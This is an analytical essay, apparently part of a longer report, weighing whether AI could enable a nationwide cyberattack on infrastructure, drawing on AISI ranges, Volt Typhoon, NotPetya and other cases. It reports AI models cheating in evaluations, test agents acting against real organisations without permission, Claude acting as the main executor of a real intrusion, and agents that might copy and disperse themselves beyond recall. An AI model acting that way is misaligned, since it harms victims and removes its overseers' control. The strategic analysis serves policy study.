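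Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, says the conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. Subduing a nuclear rival is an extremely important goal, but it need not be urgent. A government could begin preparing a decade before it expected a war, giving up speed to gain intensity and control. Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations are most likely to be worthwhile in two situations, one of which is rivalry between nuclear-armed equals who expect to fight eventually. Even there, he expects only marginal changes in the balance of power.

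AI would help most by speeding up preparation, much of which consists of reading manuals, network diagrams, stolen files and code. A state with enough AI could study a hundred plants in parallel. AI could also catch some human errors. The 2016 attack partly failed because the hackers' software sent commands to the wrong addresses, which is the sort of mistake an automated check might find.

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, make the stronger claim that the trilemma exists because human teams can't manage speed, intensity and control together. They think AI systems that adapt to each target as they go would reduce the trade-off, but leave open whether AI would remove it. Four of the five authors work at Cisco or at Dreadnode, a company that develops offensive AI agents, so they have some professional interest in the answer.

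*Superintelligence Strategy* is probably right about speed, but human limits explain only part of the problem with control. Attackers can't learn from documents exactly how an old pumping station will react to a command nobody has ever sent it. They can test the command on a replica, which somebody has to build, or on the real plant, which may alert the victim. More targets also mean more chances of discovery, whether people or machines do the hacking. The paper's argument depends on AI helping the attacker on balance, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects on cyber conflict and finds no single answer about which side gains.

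### Why cyberweapons go stale

An attacker who prepares slowly also risks having its weapons stop working before the attack. Max Smeets, also at ETH Zurich, argues that cyberweapons are transitory, meaning that they lose their ability to cause harm much faster than other weapons do, although the damage they cause may be permanent. A nuclear warhead built 25 years ago can still destroy a city, but a program that exploits a software flaw can become useless before the attacker has ever run it, because someone else has found or used the flaw first and the victim has installed a fix.

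How long a weapon lasts depends on the flaw, the access and the payload, and on how capable the attacker and defender are. Weapons probably last longer in OT, because operators have to test a fix before installing it, may have to stop the plant to install it, and keep machinery for decades. But attackers usually reach OT through an office network, where staff change passwords and replace computers much more often. Tricking employees into giving access tends to work for longer than any single flaw, because a software update doesn't prevent it.

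This decay limits how many operators a team can be ready to attack at once. Suppose a team can prepare attacks on 20 operators a year, and a quarter of its prepared attacks stop working each year. Its stock stops growing at 80 operators, where it loses 20 a year, so it will never have 100 ready. If AI lets the team prepare 40 a year, the ceiling rises to 160, and it passes 100 in the fourth year. These figures are invented, but they show that faster preparation can make up for decay, and that a slow team may never have enough attacks ready for a whole country.

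Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to slow the decay as well, through a system that watches every target continuously, adjusts when something changes and keeps several ways in. They think Israel already comes close, with hidden access across Iran's fuel, steel, banking and broadcasting industries, and they argue that people alone couldn't keep track of so many targets. The attacks they list are public, but they largely infer that AI helps maintain the access. They acknowledge that open sources contain no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign.

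Constant maintenance also makes hiding harder, even though AI can make the labour nearly free. A program that keeps checking its target generates network traffic and log entries, and each repair to a lost connection is another small break-in that somebody could notice.

Strategists disagree about how decay would affect how long a government would wait. Some expect leaders to save a weapon they can use only once, while others expect them to strike before they lose it. A state that had spent years preparing thousands of targets would face both pressures, and would lose some of those targets each month it waited.

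### Volt Typhoon

The clearest public case of pre-positioned access is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says China sponsors. American agencies and companies first disclosed its activity in May 2023. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, announced on 7 February 2024 (NSA, 2024), gives a much fuller account. Several American agencies issued it with partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

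The agencies had confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. The victims were in the mainland United States and elsewhere, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. Some were small organisations with weak security that supplied critical services to bigger ones or to important places. In some networks, the agencies saw signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years.

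The agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt OT in a major crisis or war with the United States, because neither their targets nor their behaviour looked like ordinary spying. After getting in, the hackers did little except study the network and collect passwords. They came back to the same organisations for years to check that their access still worked. In one case they probably stole the network's password database from three servers over four years. American officials have suggested that China might want to delay a US military mobilisation. China publicly denies involvement, although American officials reportedly took remarks by Chinese diplomats at a private meeting in December 2024 as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan.

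The Volt Typhoon intrusions are strong evidence that a state can get into the networks of many infrastructure operators in several sectors and stay there for years. The hackers worked largely by hand and used little custom software. Much of the work was repetitive, so AI could probably extend a campaign like this to many more organisations.

It is weaker evidence for the other things a nationwide attack requires. Most of the known access was to office networks. In some cases the hackers could also have reached OT, and in one confirmed case they had entered a control system and could have moved to a second. CISA mentions possible disruption to energy and water controls and server-room cooling. But the hackers would still have needed to learn what damage they could do at each site, and nobody has publicly shown that they had payloads to do it or a way to trigger them all at once.

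The discovery also shows how hackers who have stayed hidden in one network for years can lose access because an unrelated company recognises the same methods in another. After the first disclosure, investigators found that the activity was part of a wider campaign, and the 2024 advisory included guidance for other organisations on how to search for it.

### A hundred operators

Suppose a country depends on 100 operators, and attackers must disable at least 80 of them for the attack to count as nationwide. If the attempt on each operator succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of a nationwide attack is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 80 through 100 successes.

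If 100 independent attacks each have a 70% chance of working, the chance that at least 80 work is about 2%. It rises to 56% if each has an 80% chance, and to over 99% if each has a 90% chance. The increase is steep because, with this many attacks, the number that work is usually close to the average. At 70%, the attackers should expect about 70 successes, give or take five, which is well short of 80.

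A 90% chance of success at each operator is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The attackers need access, knowledge, a suitable payload that survives until the day of the attack, and a working trigger. If each of these five steps, counting the payload's survival separately, has a 95% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, a single attack works about 77% of the time, and the chance of at least 80 successes is only about 30%. Reaching 90% per operator would require roughly 98% at every step. AI could help the attackers get closer by checking their work and preparing a second method wherever the first looked doubtful.

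Staying hidden everywhere is even less likely. If defenders have a 1% chance of discovering each foothold in a given year, the chance that they find none of the 100 that year is 37%. At 5%, it is 0.6%. The fact that a few footholds have lasted for years doesn't show that the yearly discovery rate is low, because even at 5%, about 77% of footholds would last five years.

The attackers can tolerate some discoveries if each happens independently. If each of 100 footholds had a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, they would lose about five and could spend the year replacing them. But real operators buy the same software and read the same security warnings, so a discovery at one makes discoveries at others more likely.

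### One supplier, many victims

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the system that managed KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems, cutting off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

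Every modem received commands from the same place, so the attackers needed only one way in, one payload and one trigger, and did not have to break into each customer's network or study each customer's equipment. NotPetya spread through Ukraine from a similar starting point, an automatic update to a popular accounting program. Bahrami and colleagues report that attacks on Iran's fuel payment system disabled about 80% of the country's more than 4,300 filling stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023. They attribute both attacks to Israel.

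The next table shows how sharing suppliers changes the 100-operator example. In the middle column, five suppliers each serve 20 operators, and an attack on a supplier either disables all 20 or fails completely. The attackers therefore need to succeed against at least four suppliers. In the last column, one supplier serves all 100 operators.

| Chance that each attack works | 100 independent operators | Five suppliers, 20 operators each | One supplier |
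|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 53% | 70% |
| 80% | 56% | 74% | 80% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 92% | 90% |

The average number of disabled operators is the same across each row. Sharing greatly helps attackers whose methods are unreliable, since they no longer need dozens of separate attacks to succeed. It slightly hurts attackers whose methods are very good, because one failure can now ruin the whole plan.

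A shared supplier usually gives an attacker access to only one kind of service or equipment, which limits its use for a superweapon. Viasat's customers lost satellite internet, and Iranian drivers had trouble buying fuel. Viasat said its modems had no physical damage, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was often the quickest way to get customers back online. Some software runs across many industries, so an attack through its supplier could spread more widely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world within hours. But power grids kept running, and technicians could repair the computers.

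Physical equipment varies much more than office software, although the difference may be shrinking. Maschmeyer expects simpler and more standardised industrial systems to make it easier to cause physical effects on a large scale. If many power stations used the same controllers and remote maintenance service, attackers would need to learn fewer systems and break into fewer places.

### One discovery, many searches

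Defenders can benefit from similarity too. If every operator has the same flaw, one fix can close it everywhere. If the attackers behave the same way in every network, a description from one victim helps all the others search for them. In the extreme case, any discovery exposes the whole campaign, so attackers who could otherwise tolerate five losses can tolerate none. Their chance of getting through a year intact is then 37% if each foothold has a 1% risk of discovery and 0.6% if each has a 5% risk.

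Real defenders are much less coordinated than that. In October 2014 the security company iSight publicly reported that the group behind the later Ukrainian blackouts was using a zero-day against energy companies. The first blackout came fourteen months later. A warning helps only if operators read it, look for the intruder and know how to remove it. A small water company may have nobody assigned to do this.

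Attackers can reduce the danger by using different methods in each network, so that one discovery reveals little about the others. This would take human teams far more work, because they could not reuse one program many times. AI could make such variety practical, and this may be the most important way it could strengthen the second premise. But a hundred attacks built by the same AI model may be less varied than they look. If the model makes a mistake about a common type of controller, it could repeat the mistake at every site, and defenders who learn to recognise patterns in its work could find the attacks in many places.

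Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense for attackers to use up their best resources on everything at once. Most states have good reason to hold back in this way, since they will want some access left for the next crisis. That reason would matter much less to a government that expected one attack to settle the conflict.

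## What AI systems can do against infrastructure networks

The third premise is that AI gives states skill and labour they lacked. More skill would let them enter better-protected networks and understand unfamiliar machinery, and more labour would let them do both at thousands of sites. Researchers have tested AI on parts of this work in controlled conditions, against targets easier than real ones. Attackers have started using AI against real infrastructure, but outsiders can only partly tell how much it helped them.

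### Two simulated networks

The most informative controlled tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates new AI models. AISI built two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, but it is closer to an attack on infrastructure because its target is an industrial control system.

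Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. No model had yet finished Cooling Tower.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The titles and summaries on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 mention no newer result on Cooling Tower.

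The model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can succeed, but ten attempts are too few to estimate closely how often it would. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Each step of the industrial range also seems harder. To finish 32 steps 60% of the time, a model must complete each step about 98% of the time on average. Finishing the industrial range's seven steps 30% of the time requires only about 84% per step. AISI may just have made Cooling Tower's steps bigger.

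### Industrial equipment or ordinary computers

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The failure therefore provides almost no evidence about the model's ability to attack operational technology (OT), and AISI pointed out that it did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks.

The success in May is also hard to interpret, because AISI's account gives the number of successful attempts but not the route the model took. The model must have got through or bypassed the sections that had stopped the earlier version. It may then have worked out how the industrial equipment behaved, or taken over a computer already authorized to control the equipment and used it as an operator would.

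Interrupting a service and destroying the equipment behind it take very different abilities. An attacker who controls an operator's computer can do whatever that computer allows, which was enough to cut off power in Ukraine in 2015. Destroying a machine usually takes knowledge of that machine. An AI model that was very good at attacking ordinary computers could therefore cause many interruptions without being able to destroy much equipment.

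AI agents have done well on at least some industrial security problems. In a 48-hour contest that Dragos ran in 2025 with more than 1,000 teams, an AI agent was in first place between the seventh and eighth hours. Its operators paused it after a day, when it had solved 32 of the 34 challenges, and it finished sixth. But the challenges called for skills such as analysing malicious software and network traffic, which help an attacker understand a plant but are not the same as attacking one.

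### What the ranges leave out

In both of AISI's ranges, the model starts inside a small network that has security weaknesses and nobody defending it. The networks lack security tools that companies often have, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

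The lack of any penalty for failure greatly raises the chance of success. If each attempt at Cooling Tower has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failed attempt alerts the operator, who then locks the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%.

But a lot of real infrastructure is small and weakly defended. A rural water company with no security staff may not be much harder to attack than the range. The range's lack of defenders matters more for large electricity companies, which an attacker would also have to disable to bring down a country.

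Cheating is another reason for caution. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut may not have demonstrated the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

AISI's results could also understate what a state could do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expects that more tokens would produce better results. A government preparing for war could spend far more on each target.

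AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. It has also compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs by seven models. It published that exercise mainly as an incident report because some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI judges the danger of its models under a set of company rules called the Preparedness Framework. It first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026. The next level is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

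- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems in the real world, and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated Critical. The evidence OpenAI published supports the first condition for that label much better than the second. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra found and exploited two zero-days during that test. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer,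 and separately gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

The "Critical" label can mislead readers who are thinking about infrastructure, because it is a level of risk that a model can reach without ever attacking a power station or a water plant. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes tests that involve browsers and operating systems but no industrial equipment. The tests are still relevant because infrastructure companies run the same kinds of software, and attackers usually reach operational technology (OT) through the office network. But an attacker who has broken into a computer still has more steps to complete before they can attack a turbine.

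Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar gap, since none of the four cyber capability evaluations it lists is an industrial range.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its main test, models try to achieve set goals against real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the success rates on that test and on Irregular's two others.

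| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The improvement on long attacks may matter most for the third premise, since those scenarios require planning and recovery from mistakes. GovAI identified coordinating many different skills as the main obstacle to a large attack on the grid, and the long-attack scenarios are the closest of Irregular's tests to that problem.

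The last row shows that Astra was hardly any better than its predecessor at staying unnoticed, though it was far better at breaking in. That is a problem for an attacker who wants to prepare slowly. Irregular's evasion score comes from short exercises and can't be converted into a yearly risk of discovery, but it suggests that AI systems' ability to hide has not improved as fast as their ability to break in.

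OpenAI and Irregular also describe Astra's limits differently. OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, while Irregular says that the capabilities it saw fell short of successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". They can both be right if they use different standards for "hardened". A large grid operator with good security might or might not meet Irregular's standard, and a neglected water company almost certainly would not.

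OpenAI restricts who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring it for harmful actions. These safeguards may stop criminals, but they would do little against a government with a comparable model of its own. Governments without one could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

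### Attack plans for water and power

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, has tested AI on industrial targets more directly. It asked ten models to find weaknesses in systems such as water treatment and electricity distribution and to plan attacks on them. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study consisted of 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 were individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts to produce a complete plan, and 576 were simulated runs.

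The 90% figure comes from only three of the ten models, which produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier did so in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, according to Sabin's (2026) Axios report, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

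Oddly, a model anyone can download beat three of the frontier models. This may be because some models refused to help, in which case their low scores would reflect safeguards more than skill. Frenos has not named the models, so nobody else can easily check this or repeat the test.

The tests also gave the models a good deal of help. Frenos supplied information about the targets, and the models had to work out the steps to a set goal. They sometimes left out essential steps or assumed they had access they did not have. Frenos says its study does not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. But its co-founder, Harry Thomas, told Axios that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better software around the models could have improved their results.

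Frenos has a commercial interest in operators worrying about such attacks, which is a reason to want an independent test of its figures before relying on them.

Even if the figures are right, a 90% success rate at planning would not be enough for a nationwide attack. In the example with 100 independent operators, a 95% chance of success at each of five steps gave the attackers about a 30% chance overall. If one of those steps is learning how the plant works, and the attackers get it right only 90% of the time, their overall chance falls to about 8%. Experts could check and correct the plans, but then the attackers would again be short of experts.

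### The water utility in Monterrey

The clearest public case of an attacker using commercial AI to target OT comes from Mexico, where an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. They found substantial evidence that the attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the intrusions, according to ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026). Gambit asked Dragos to help with the industrial side of the investigation.

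One victim was the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, which the attacker entered in January. Claw Times, a website that summarised Dragos's findings, reports that Claude was "the primary technical executor of the intrusion" and that it picked out the industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. Yeni Şafak reports that the attacker then tried and failed to get into the operational controls.

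Claude's recognition of the control systems is probably the part of this story most useful to someone planning a much larger attack. A state with hidden access to thousands of office networks would need to know which of them led to OT, and until recently people had to look through each one. If AI can do this sorting reliably, the state can save its specialists for the networks that lead to OT.

The failure is harder to interpret. Claude may not have been good enough, the utility may have separated its networks well, or the attacker may not have tried very hard. One failed attempt is not enough to tell which, and it is weak evidence about what the stronger models released since January could do. But in this case, getting an AI deep into the utility's office network did not automatically give the attacker control of the water.

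### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, American agencies including the NSA and the FBI warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. These programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps, and they are common in energy, water and agriculture. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as calling this "an active threat" rather than a theoretical risk.

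The attackers searched the internet for poorly protected controllers and disguised their software as monitoring tools. The agencies said that AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop working tools, and called this an evolution in the attackers' abilities. They used the term "AI-assisted development", meaning that people used AI to write attack software. An AI that chose the targets and ran the attack by itself would be a much bigger change.

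The agencies did not identify the attackers. TechRadar also describes a July attack, with signs of Iranian involvement, on the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In another Axios article, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, Sabin (2026) reports that the type of device in the August warning has played a key role in the continuing attacks on American water systems.

So far, these attacks seem to have done little damage. In some towns the hackers affected the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Thirty water systems are only about 0.06% of the country's total.

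Since at least March 2026, a group that American agencies believe is linked to Iran has attacked controllers at government facilities, water systems and energy companies without exploiting any software flaw, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The controllers were reachable from outside, and the group used the manufacturers' own configuration software. It is unclear how much the group needed AI, which mostly saves time against targets like these.

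The time AI saves could still matter. Markus Mueller, of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told Axios that attackers once might have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could attack it successfully. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 first spent months inside the power companies' networks. If AI could shorten that preparation to a few weeks, the same team could prepare attacks on many more targets a year.

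*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers avoid failures in operations against industrial systems but would not improve the operations of less sophisticated attackers. The August warning suggests that the paper underestimated how much AI would help weaker attackers, at least when their targets are badly protected. The prediction about advanced attackers matters more for a superweapon, but there is little public evidence for or against it.

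Kaspersky, a Russian security company, thinks most attackers still can't wreck industrial plants because they know too little about the machinery. It also believes that industrial firms are asking public AI models to solve problems with their operational technology, and expects attackers eventually to benefit from the knowledge that builds up in those models, Help Net Security reports. This prediction is speculative because it depends on AI companies training their models on those conversations, and on the models then revealing details useful at another plant.

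### Swarms of agents and ordinary hackers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast about swarms of AI agents, which are large numbers of AI programs working together. A capable swarm would be the most direct way to make the third premise true, because each agent could study and attack a different plant. The idea has some support from a recent incident in which agents taking a hacking test compromised another company's systems. OpenAI says the incident has shaped its approach to safety.

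Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, thinks talk of catastrophes caused by fully independent AI can distract people from the attacks already happening. He says the danger is less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most realise. His views appear in *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”* ("We will see loss of life"), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Financial Times reporting.

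Lee does agree with Amodei's warning that people will die, but for different reasons. He considers it a safe prediction that cyberattacks on OT will kill people, and he is worried about human attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do. The Russian groups behind the Ukrainian blackouts have collected years of information from their operations, and Lee thinks they could put it into a model and move on to larger attacks.

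Lee's scenario is more plausible in the near term because it requires less of the AI. The hackers already know how to attack a grid, and the model only has to help them do it more often. But what they learned in Ukraine is partly specific to Ukrainian equipment, so it would be less useful against a country with a different kind of grid.

Other evidence in the article suggests that people still run these attacks. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and roughly 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Not all the recent attacks involved AI, and none that the company analysed was fully automated. The increase began before AI tools were widespread.

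Criminals may be a poor guide to what states can do, though. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, says most attackers won't spend money on zero-days if they can trick somebody into giving up a password. He thinks China, Russia and the United States build advanced tools and save them for later, so the public sees only the ones they use.

Whether AI works alone or under human direction makes little difference to the superweapon claim, because a powerful state already has skilled hackers but too few to prepare thousands of attacks. A swarm might eliminate that shortage, and Lee's version would reduce it.

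### From one plant to a country

Nobody has publicly shown an AI system breaking a heavy machine. Cooling Tower is a simulation, so a successful attack on it damages no real equipment, and it can respond only in ways its designers thought of. A convincing test of destructive software needs real equipment, as the Aurora test did, and AI would not make that equipment much cheaper.

The tests are also very short compared with a real campaign. The longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tasks would take a human expert up to 12 hours, and the best models now complete nearly all of them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If models can already handle 12-hour tasks and that rate continues, they will handle 2,000-hour tasks, about one person's working year, in roughly three years.

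That calculation could easily be wrong in either direction. Progress might be faster, since the newest models have beaten the trend. Attackers can also divide a year's work among many agents, so they may not need a single agent that can work alone for a year. But AISI says its curve is not a prediction, and preparing to attack a real plant involves more waiting, hiding and dealing with surprises than solving a self-contained puzzle.

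The largest gap between these cases and a national attack is in the number and variety of targets. AISI's ranges each contain one small network. The Mexican attacker entered a single water utility and did not reach the controls, and the Minnesota attack affected 30 small systems in one state. A national attack would have to disable thousands of operators, including the best-defended ones, and success against 30 badly protected water systems is weak evidence that it could.

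A much better test would have an AI system attack a dozen different simulated plants at once, with real industrial controllers and human defenders. The system would have to find its own way in, stay hidden for months and cause damage that the defenders could not quickly undo. Defenders who caught it at one plant could warn the others. No public test is nearly this demanding. A system that passed would still have shown only that it could attack a dozen plants, and a country has thousands.

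## Whether the attack would stay on its target

A state able to disable thousands of operators would still have to keep the damage where it wanted it. This is the fourth premise, and it contains four requirements:

- The attack has to hit the intended country. If it also damages other countries, their governments may side with the victim, and some of them may have nuclear weapons.
- It has to spare the attacker and its allies, although they probably use much of the same software and equipment as the victim.
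- It has to avoid nuclear systems. This means nuclear command and control as well as the weapons themselves, and any civilian power or data lines that they depend on.
- It has to stop when told. The attacker needs to be able to cancel the attack beforehand, halt it partway through and disable whatever remains in the victim's networks afterwards.

Even perfectly accurate software can't keep the damage inside one country if the infrastructure crosses the border. The 2003 blackout started in Ohio and reached Ontario. An attack on the American grid could therefore black out parts of Canada even if it infected only American computers.

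An attacker trying to avoid nuclear systems may not know which networks to leave alone. States keep the layout of nuclear command and control secret, so the attacker would have to spy on those networks to identify them. A victim who discovered the spying would probably assume that the nuclear networks were the target.

### NotPetya

NotPetya is the best-known case of an attack on one country spreading around the world. On 27 June 2017, hackers distributed the program by hiding it in an update to a small Ukrainian company's accounting software. Once inside a network, it copied itself automatically from computer to computer. Its ransom demand was a disguise, since victims who paid could not recover their files.

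Foreign companies caught NotPetya through their Ukrainian offices. On many corporate networks, a computer in Kyiv had much the same connections as one in Copenhagen, so the program could quickly travel from the local office to the rest of the company. A Wired list on the magazine site Zinio gives the approximate losses that some of the largest victims reported:

| Company | Home country | Loss |
|---|---|---|
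| Merck (medicines) | United States | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | United States | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (construction) | France | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | Denmark | $300 million |
| Mondelēz (food) | United States | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | Britain | $129 million |

These six companies, all based in NATO countries, lost almost $2.3 billion between them. The White House put worldwide losses at more than $10 billion, according to *MACI NotPetya* (2023), a case study by EuRepoC, a European research group that records cyber incidents.

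NotPetya also disrupted services that people depend on. It affected loading and unloading at 76 Maersk ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. A Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

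The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage from NotPetya was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The 80% can't refer to financial losses, because Maschmeyer's figure for Ukraine's loss, 0.5% of its annual output, comes to roughly $560 million, or about 6% of the White House's total. ESET was probably counting infected computers. If so, most of the computers NotPetya infected were in the country it targeted, although other countries bore most of the cost.

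NotPetya also infected computers in its makers' own country, including those of the Russian oil company Rosneft. Russia cited these infections when it denied responsibility (Fortune, 2018).

It is unclear how hard the hackers behind NotPetya tried to confine it. Maschmeyer thinks they lost control of it, while the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which suggests that they did not much care where it spread. If they never tried to confine it, NotPetya is weak evidence about how well a careful attacker could.

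Russia suffered little for the spillover. Britain and the United States publicly blamed it nearly eight months later, and in 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. But most of the damage was to office computers, and an attacker who accidentally broke power stations in a dozen countries could not count on such a mild response.

Stuxnet shows that a weapon can spread widely and still damage only its intended target. It reached tens of thousands of computers, many of them outside Iran, but its payload ran only where it found the particular arrangement of controllers at Natanz. It also contained a date after which it stopped spreading. Its makers could limit the damage because they knew exactly what they wanted to break. A nationwide attack would need a similar check for every type of target, and a pump controller in the victim's country may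 be identical to one in an ally's.

### Military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, expect future cyberweapons to be much harder to control than earlier ones. The military AI cyber agents they describe would plan and carry out whole operations without people. They worry that a state could lose control of such an agent long before anyone builds superintelligence.

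Their case for feasibility follows the "cyber kill chain", in which the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to achieving the attacker's goal. They give examples of AI tools performing each of the first six stages with little or no human help, some from research prototypes and others from reports of state hackers using chatbots. To combine the tools into one weapon, a state would need an "operations module", an AI that directs the others and decides what to do next.

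Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that the last stage, where the agent has to decide for itself what to damage and when, is the weak point. They describe a reliable operations module as technically possible rather than as something that exists, and they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent. Their worked example is also an easy case compared with an attack on infrastructure, since the agent wipes an electoral commission's records and does not have to break a machine.

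They give two reasons why states would want these agents early. The ability to cut off electricity, fuel and water is a powerful threat. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating automatically if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear forces. States in a race might then field their agents before testing them properly.

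The dead hand is useful because it works when nobody is left to give orders. That makes it a poor fit for the weapon in *Superintelligence Strategy*, since a government that hopes to subdue a nuclear rival needs an attack it can call off. Any state that feared falling behind could still feel the pressure to deploy early.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Software that goes out of control does not eventually run out of fuel or ammunition as a physical weapon does, and Dubber and Lazar think an agent able to copy itself could become almost impossible to remove. Its makers might build in this ability, or the agent might start copying itself because that helped it complete its task. It could also split its AI model into pieces, run them on computers in different countries and keep spare copies of each piece. If defenders shut down some of the computers, the rest would replace what was lost,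 and nobody could be sure they had found every piece.

They concede that an AI model split up in this way would be slow, because its pieces would constantly have to exchange data over unreliable connections. They regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

A state can avoid much of this danger by keeping the model in its own data centre and sending commands from there. It could then stop the agent by turning off its own computers, although payloads already set to go off would remain. Dispersal makes sense mainly for a state that expects an enemy to bomb its data centres or cut its connections, and that state would give up some of its ability to recall the weapon.

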